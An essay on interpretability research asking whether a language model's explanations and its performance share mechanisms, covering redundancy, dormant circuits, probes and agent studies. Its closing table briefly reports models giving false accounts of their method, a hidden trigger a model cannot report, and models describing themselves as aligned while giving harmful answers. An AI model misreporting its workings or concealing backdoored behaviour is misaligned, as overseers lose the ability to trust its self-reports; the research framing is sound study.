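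If a person can explain something well, that is decent evidence that they can do it, because the principles in the explanation normally also guide their actions. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't assume this of a language model, because different mechanisms may produce its explanation and its performance.

Some of their evidence concerns redundancy. One team searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task, penalising the reuse of connections, and found many circuits with little overlap. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary. When researchers suppressed an attention head that copies the name "Mary", other heads in later layers copied it instead.

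Redundancy complicates any test of shared structure. Suppose a model uses one state both to apply a rule and to describe it, but has a backup for the description. If an experimenter removed the shared state, the model would misapply the rule but still describe it correctly, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the description had never depended on that state. Queloz and Beckmann describe a closely related mistake, the localisation fallacy, in which a researcher finds one sound circuit for a task and assumes that a model not using it must be relying on something unsound. Redundancy is less of a problem when the experimenter swaps the shared state for another instead of removing it, if the backup stays inactive while the original is working.

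Other evidence shows that a good mechanism can be present and have too little effect:

- It may stay dormant. Some of Llama 3's arithmetic heuristics are active only for a limited range of numbers.
- The model may apply it to the wrong input. A model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan contained an accurate street map, but on unfamiliar routes it lost track of where the taxi was.
- Other mechanisms may overrule it. One circuit correctly judges whether a syllogism is valid, but a model is less likely to accept a valid one if its premises are absurd, such as that all vegetations are institutions.
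- The model may have too little room to compute, as when it has to answer without writing out any steps.

On this view, the model could have understood something about the ABAB scheme even though its poem failed, whereas the name "potemkin" implies that it understood nothing. It could define the scheme and recognise the bad rhyme, and we can't tell from its behaviour alone which of these obstacles kept it from finding a good one.

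Cases of explaining without applying don't rule out a shared representation, because a shared representation need not control every output. Suppose the model's representation of the scheme adds 2 to the score of "shout" and nothing to that of "soft", while the meaning of the line adds 3 to "soft" and nothing to "shout". "Soft" wins by 3 to 2, even though the model used its representation of the scheme. If that representation were twice as strong, "shout" would win by 4 to 3. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar result in an experiment on balancing brackets, where amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

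This reply can be used to excuse any failure. It is testable only if it implies that the shared representation affects the output even when other influences outweigh it. Researchers could change the requested scheme from ABAB to AABB and measure the probability of "shout" at the end of the third line. If the probability falls, the scheme was influencing the choice. If it stays the same, the model was probably not using its representation of the scheme, and its explanation came from something else.

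Measures of what a model represents can also exaggerate the gap between representation and behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to distinguish hazardous medical cases from harmless ones. The probe had a 98.2 per cent chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the model's answers detected only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. A model that ranked every case perfectly could also miss half the hazards if it flagged only the cases it was very sure about. As with any probe, success also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

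Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using agents that navigate grids described in text. The agents often represented their situation more reliably than their moves suggested. When the researchers inserted written reasoning from a different decision, the agents' moves followed it, but editing activations during the reasoning had limited control over the moves. Written reasoning may therefore be one of the main ways a model's knowledge controls its actions.

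This fits a result that Queloz and Beckmann report about reasoning models. One such model's written reasoning consisted of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the original model it came from already had internal signatures of the same moves. A simple classifier that prompted the original model to make the right move at the right time closed most of the performance gap between the two models, so much of what the original model lacked was coordination of these moves.

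Still, Queloz and Beckmann support polyphony more directly than they support separate mechanisms for explaining and applying. Most of the experiments show several mechanisms contributing to the same task. Only the addition example compares a model's explanation with its internal process, and there the model is explaining how it got its answer. The evidence also comes mainly from small or older models, although Queloz and Beckmann argue that larger ones should be at least as able to form sound general circuits. Llama's calculator, which they also discuss, shows that a model can use one circuit for several tasks. Polyphony means we can't safely assume that a good explanation and a good performance rely on the same mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they usually rely on separate ones.

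### What each gap counts against

| Kind of gap | Example | What it tells against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definition, incorrect use | The ABAB poem | Inferring from a good explanation that the model will apply the concept well |
| Knowledge that the model uses only after a reminder | Mary and the mouldy crisps | Assuming that a model uses everything it could report |
| Correct answer, false account of the method | 36 + 59 | Trusting reports about process; it says little about reports of content |
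| Good performance on the trained task, poor report | Choices between washing machines in the partly trained model | The claim that any successful generalisation brings accurate self-report |
| Information that the model doesn't put in reportable form unless asked | Counting characters to break a line | Relying on a model's reportable content to reveal everything it is using |
| Conditional behaviour that the model can't report | The hidden trigger | Treating a model's denial as evidence that it has no such behaviour |
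| Broad behaviour that the model misdescribes | Models that gave harmful answers on many subjects but described themselves as aligned | The premise that a model can report whatever it uses widely, unless answering questions counts as a single task |
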